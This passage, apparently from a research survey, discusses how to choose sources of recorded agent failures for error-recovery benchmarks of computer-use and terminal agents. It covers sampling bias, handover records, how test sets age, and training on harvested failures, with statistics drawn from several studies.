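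## Whose failures should a model be tested on?

The model that produced a failure determines the damage and the history that the recovering model starts with. Failures can come from one weak model, a mixture of models, or the recovering model itself. The best choice depends on whether the test is meant to compare models, show how a model handles its own mistakes, or predict how well it will take over from another model.

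### One weak source

A weak model fails often, so collecting failures from it takes fewer runs. Collecting 300 failures takes about 600 runs at a failure rate of 50%, but about 6,000 at 5%. A weak model also fails tasks that the recovering models could do from a clean start. When those models fail from the state it left, the cause is more likely to be the inherited damage or history than the difficulty of the task. If the weak model isn't one of the models under test, as with gpt-4o-mini in *Recovery-Bench*, the comparison is also fairer because every tested model starts from another model's mistakes.

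The main drawback is that a strong model might never make the errors in such a set. It could score well by repairing obvious slips and still overlook its own subtler mistakes.

However, a weak model's errors aren't always easy to repair. In AndroidFlux, Lim and colleagues had the six source models of the human-verified set try to recover from each other's errors as well as their own. On the 65 cases restored by replay, they recovered in 54 of 102 attempts (53%) when the error came from Gemini Flash 3.0, but in 1 of 60 when it came from Qwen3-VL-2B, the weakest of the six from a clean start. General-purpose models that weren't sources showed a similar gap, with average recovery rates of 61.0% on Gemini's errors and 10.0% on Qwen's.

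Lim and colleagues explain the differences between sources by the type of error. After an execution error, the plan is still sound and the agent can repeat the step. After a direction error, it must first notice that it is on the wrong route. About a fifth of Qwen3-VL-2B's errors were execution errors, compared with two fifths of Gemini's. But if models had repaired every execution error and nothing else, they would still have recovered from about a fifth of Qwen3-VL-2B's errors, far more than 1 in 60. Differences between the tasks may explain much of the rest. The researchers took only one run per task, so each source's errors come from different tasks, and Qwen3-VL-2B's tasks may have been harder.

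### A mixture of sources

A set of failures from several agents covers more kinds of mistake while still giving every model the same cases. GUI-RobustEval draws on failures from 12 agents. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a test built from long desktop tasks, draws on 619 failures from six agents, including GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

Strong agents rarely fail short tasks, so Hu and colleagues made the tasks longer. They started with the desktop tasks in MyPCBench, 85.0% of which GPT 5.5 completed in at least one of three attempts, and joined them so that the result of one became an input to the next. The agent now had to get values that the original instructions had stated, such as a quantity to order, from its own earlier work, where a mistake could affect later steps. In 78.1% of the labelled failures, the error became visible three or more steps after the root cause, with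 a median delay of 17 steps. When started from the restored errors, no agent completed more than 25.5% of the tasks, even with three attempts at each.

A long list of sources doesn't guarantee a balanced mixture. Lim and colleagues balanced the 80 human-verified cases by hand as far as they could. Gemini Flash supplied 22, Qwen3-VL-2B supplied 14, and the other four models supplied 11 each. The 312 automatically labelled cases come from 21 sources, but four of them supply 212 cases, or 68%:

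| Source | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash | 72 | 23.1% |
| GUI-Owl-32B | 49 | 15.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B, July version | 49 | 15.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B, other version | 42 | 13.5% |
| Six sources with 6 to 24 cases each | 73 | 23.4% |
| Eleven sources with 1 to 5 cases each | 27 | 8.7% |

The approximation used earlier for weighted cases also gives an effective number of sources. The 312 cases are as varied as a set drawn equally from about 7.5 sources, or 5.7 if the two versions of Gemma count as one. The figure for the 80 cases is 5.5. The larger set therefore adds many cases and tasks but little variety in where the errors came from.

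Lim and colleagues say their pipeline finds more usable errors in runs by weaker or more verbose models. Weakness can't be the whole explanation, because GUI-Owl-32B passed 64.7% of AndroidWorld's tasks from a clean start and supplied 49 cases, while Qwen3-VL-2B passed 28.4% and supplied 24.

The imbalance also means some models are tested on many more of their own errors than others are. Gemma made 29% of the errors in the larger set, GUI-Owl-32B made 16%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro made none. An experimenter can weight each source equally or score each model only on other models' errors, but the second option gives every source model a slightly different test.

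### The model's own failures

An agent that works alone has to recover only from its own mistakes, so its own failures are the most relevant test. The history of those failed runs also needs no conversion.

Such a test can expose weaknesses that a clean-start score doesn't show. Kimi-K3 completed 66.9% of MyPCBench tasks from a clean start, but Hu and colleagues found that it noticed at most 18.5% of the errors in its own failed runs. These figures measure different things on different tasks, so the gap between them doesn't show how much an error lowers performance. The low rate of noticing suggests that Kimi-K3 would often have carried on from a false premise without help.

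Testing each model on its own failures makes models harder to compare, because each one faces different cases. *ReTerm*, the method for training terminal agents, reports in its error analysis that the trained model recovered more often than its base model after every type of error, but each model was recovering from errors in its own runs. If training made the errors milder, the recovery rate would rise even if the model was no better at repairing a given error.

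Testing several models on one model's failures creates a different bias. Suppose two agents each make 100 wrong-file errors and 100 wrong-date errors. Agent C corrects 80% of the wrong files and 20% of the wrong dates, while Agent D does the reverse, so both correct half of their errors. C's uncorrected errors consist of 20 wrong files and 80 wrong dates. If both agents resume from these 100 errors, the expected results are:

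$$\text{C: } 20 \times 0.8 + 80 \times 0.2 = 32, \qquad \text{D: } 20 \times 0.2 + 80 \times 0.8 = 68.$$

D looks twice as good because the set contains mainly errors that C is bad at correcting. C would look twice as good on D's failures. The two would correctly score as equals on a set with the same number of failures from each.

This bias affects one of Hu and colleagues' comparisons. They trained a much smaller model, ReRail-35B-A3B, on recoveries, and it did better than Kimi-K3 on Kimi-K3's own failures when it took over soon after the error. But they count an action as a root cause only if the source agent didn't undo it, so every case is one that Kimi-K3, but not the smaller model, had already failed to correct once.

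AndroidFlux allows a fairer comparison between a model's own errors and others', because all six source models faced all 65 replayed cases. These counts come from its table of recovery rates by source:

| Model | Recovered from its own errors | Recovered from the other five models' errors | The other five models, on this model's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile-Agent-v3-32B | 3 of 10 | 24 of 55 | 6 of 50 |
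| Gemini Flash 3.0 | 9 of 17 | 7 of 48 | 45 of 85 |
| GUI-Owl-32B | 1 of 10 | 13 of 55 | 10 of 50 |
| MAI-UI-8B | 3 of 9 | 17 of 56 | 11 of 45 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 0 of 10 | 8 of 55 | 1 of 50 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0 of 9 | 14 of 56 | 10 of 45 |
| Total | 16 of 65 (25%) | 83 of 325 (26%) | 83 of 325 (26%) |

Taken together, the six models recovered from their own errors and from other models' errors at almost the same rate. Gemini Flash recovered from 53% of its own errors and 15% of other models', but the other five models also recovered from 53% of Gemini's errors, so those cases were easier.

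Lim and colleagues found that only one of the six models repaired its own errors better than all the others did, and they take this as a sign that a model isn't necessarily the best at repairing the states in which it first fails. But with six models, we would expect about one to come first on its own errors by chance. The 65 attempts on own errors are also too few to rule out a difference of ten points in either direction. The cases required an error but not a failed run, so a model might do worse on a set that includes only errors it had failed to correct.

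### Taking over from another model

A model should be tested on another model's failures when its job is to take over from that model. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes a system in which a small model operates the computer until a monitor flags it as stuck, and then a stronger model takes control. To test the stronger model, an experimenter should collect failures from that small model and restore the states at which the monitor triggers the handover.

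The small model's failed runs would be a poor substitute for actual handovers. Some of them might never trigger the monitor, because the small model kept making apparent progress until it submitted wrong work. They would also leave out handovers from runs that the small model would have completed by itself, where the stronger model can do harm by undoing good work.

*Do Not Restart* (2026) argues that a model taking over from another must preserve the progress it inherits as well as finish the remaining work. If the first model has already paid an invoice, a successor that pays it again makes things worse. A checker that confirms only that the invoice is paid would miss the second payment, so a handover test also has to check for repeated actions.

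The record of earlier work matters too, even when nothing has gone wrong. *ContinuityBench* interrupts ordinary runs at chosen points instead of collecting failures, and resumes the task from the live environment. The resumed agent receives no record, a structured summary, or the summary plus the full list of actions. Across three benchmarks and two models (GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash), interruption lowered average success from 41.7% to 28.0%. Taking over a task partway through can therefore greatly reduce an agent's success even without an earlier error, as the AndroidFlux scores from just before the error also suggest.

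The summary alone did better than the summary plus full history in 11 of 18 settings, which suggests that adding the full history doesn't reliably help. The result doesn't establish that the summary alone is better, because a split at least this uneven would occur about half the time if the two were equally good.

*Handoff Debt* found a clearer benefit from the full record. Its researchers interrupted a Qwen model on 75 bug-fixing tasks, usually at several points, and had three models continue from the same 181 saved repositories. Compared with the repository alone, the full record raised the share of solved tasks by 6.1 to 14.9 percentage points. It also cut the median number of actions and observations by 57% to 59%, because the successor no longer had to work out what had already been done. Written notes were much shorter and cut that number by 20% to 46%, with smaller gains in solved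 tasks.

These results seem to conflict with *Recovery-Bench*, where the full history did the most harm. But the runs in *Handoff Debt* hadn't necessarily failed. In 61 of the 181 cases, the repository already contained a working fix that the successor only had to preserve. The instructions also presented the record as evidence to check rather than as fact. An accurate account of useful work should help more than a weak model's account of a failed attempt.

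*New Model, Old Habits* (2026) supports this explanation with a more direct comparison, having models continue from either their own history or another model's. On formal reasoning problems, strong models tended to do worse with a weaker model's history, and weak models generally did better with a stronger one's. In at least one exception, a DeepSeek model did better at physics with the history of the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B than with its own, possibly because its own answers had hit the length limit.

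The format of the record can also affect which model looks best. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026) gave six models a structured account of the task's state. All six became better at finding evidence in a repository, and most became better at continuing the work, but different models scored highest on the two parts of the test. A company choosing a model to take over stalled tasks should test it with the record its system will supply.

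### How a test set ages

A fixed set of recorded failures lets researchers compare models released years apart, but it becomes less informative as models improve. New models may repair nearly every case, so their scores bunch together at the top. They may also stop making the recorded errors and start making others that the set doesn't contain, and a rising score is little evidence that they can recover from those.

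Adding harder tasks and newer sources keeps a test set relevant, but if the whole set is replaced at once, new scores can't be compared directly with earlier ones. Experimenters can avoid this by running some models on both sets. Suppose an old model recovers from 30% of the old cases and 20% of the new ones, while a new model recovers from 60% of the old and 40% of the new. Both models do worse on the new set, and the new model recovers twice as often as the old one on either set. Comparing only the old model's 30% on the old set with the new model's 40% on the new set would understate the improvement.

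This requires access to the old cases. Hu and colleagues say that the data for GUI-RobustEval are unreleased, so they could compare their errors only with its published statistics. But releasing a set lets developers train on it, deliberately or by accident.

### Training on harvested failures

Saved failures become outdated fastest when a model is learning from them. *ReTerm* first trains a model on recoveries from failures that the model produced before this training. During the reinforcement learning that follows, the model's behaviour changes and the original failures become less typical of it. *ReTerm* therefore keeps adding the current model's failures to a queue, uses the newest first, and discards the oldest when the queue is full. Each update combines eight groups of attempts at ordinary tasks with two groups of attempts to recover from saved failures.

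On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the model's clean-start score rose from 20.2% to 34.8%, while a version trained with standard reinforcement learning reached 28.0%. The benchmark has 89 tasks, so the advantage over standard training is only about six tasks and could be chance. The improvement over the untrained model is better supported, since it appeared in all four harnesses the researchers tried and ranged from 6.7 to 14.6 points.

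The training experiment by Lim and colleagues, in which Qwen3-VL-4B practised on different mixtures of situations, tested more directly whether practice on error states comes at the expense of ordinary performance. Besides recovery, the researchers measured each version's clean-start success on the same 65 tasks:

| Situations used in training | Passed from a clean start | Passed after the first error |
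|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 13 (20.0%) | 14 (21.5%) |
| UI-Genie's ordinary situations only | 15 (23.1%) | 11 (16.9%) |
| First-error states only | 12 (18.5%) | 20 (30.8%) |
| 40% UI-Genie, 35% first-error states, 25% states just before the error | 18 (27.7%) | 17 (26.2%) |

The version trained only on error states recovered most often but did worst from a clean start, where it passed one task fewer than the untrained model. The researchers conclude that a model can become over-specialised in recovery. However, in an earlier experiment, two versions that differed only in their random seed were two tasks apart from clean starts and four apart after errors, so a fall of one task is no evidence of harm, and even the gain of six in recovery is uncertain. There is much stronger evidence of a trade-off in FailPoint-X, where the robot's clean-start rate fell by 30 points after training on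 slow human recoveries.

The training may also have included some of the test tasks. The full AndroidFlux training collection covers 90 of AndroidWorld's 116 tasks, with randomly chosen details such as names and dates, so at least 39 of the 65 test tasks must have a counterpart in it. Some of the improvement could come from this overlap, but then we might expect the version trained only on error states to improve from clean starts too.

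Hu and colleagues kept all runs of the same long task on one side of the split between training and test data. After training on about 8,600 recoveries, their model noticed 35.2% of errors in the held-out states, up from 19.9%. With three attempts at each task, it also did better from a clean start. Its success rate on MyPCBench was 24.5%, compared with 9.2% before the training, and on another benchmark, Odysseys, it was 34.9%, compared with 24.1%. The MyPCBench gain may be partly due to familiarity, since the training tasks came from that benchmark. The split also doesn't separate the source models, so the trained model may have learned some habits of the agents whose errors appear in the test.

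What the model learns also depends on whether the training examples reveal that something has gone wrong. *ReTerm*'s recovery examples include a statement that the previous attempt failed. Hu and colleagues used hints to generate the recoveries but removed them before training, so their model had to learn to notice the error unaided. A model trained on examples like *ReTerm*'s might recover well when a user reports a failure but miss one that nobody has pointed out. Checking this would require testing the trained model with and without a warning, on tasks and source models absent from its training, and on new failures from its own runs.
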